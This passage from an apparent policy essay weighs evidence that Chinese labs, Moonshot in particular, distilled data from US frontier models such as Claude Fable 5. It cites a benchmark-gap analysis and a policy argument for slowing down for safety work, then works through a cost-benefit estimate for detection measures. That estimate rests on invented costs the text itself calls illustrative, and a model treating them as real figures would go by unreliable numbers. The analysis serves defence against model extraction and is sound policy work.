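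Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle the question from outside. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher because it came out too late. Anthropic released Fable on June 9, 2026, and by July 23 people were publicly arguing about whether Moonshot had copied it. That day, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the accusation and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. Six weeks is enough time to collect many answers but not much time to train a large model on them and refine it, so Moonshot could have extracted the data and still gained little from it for that model.

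Benchmark scores don't settle the matter either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy group SCSP, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. It grew while, according to the agencies, Chinese companies were distilling on a large scale. This makes distillation look less decisive, but the gap might have grown more without it. SCSP warns that a narrowing gap does not prove distillation caused it, and accepts that Chinese engineers made real progress of their own.

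Future policy could also change L. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what would happen if American companies slowed down to make time for safety work. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly has a significant influence and is easier to fix than other ways Chinese developers benefit from American technology. A defense that keeps competitors from catching up by only a few months might be worth little in an ordinary commercial race, but a lot if American companies were trying to slow down without losing their lead.

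An owner can act on strong evidence without resolving this dispute. With the invented costs and detector used earlier, and 1% extraction, the measure is worth its cost on flagged traffic if L is above about 19 cents. For a campaign the size of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the measure would have to avert a total loss of about $29 million. Someone who thinks distillation is only one factor among several could easily accept that figure. On unflagged traffic, the total would have to be about $78 billion.
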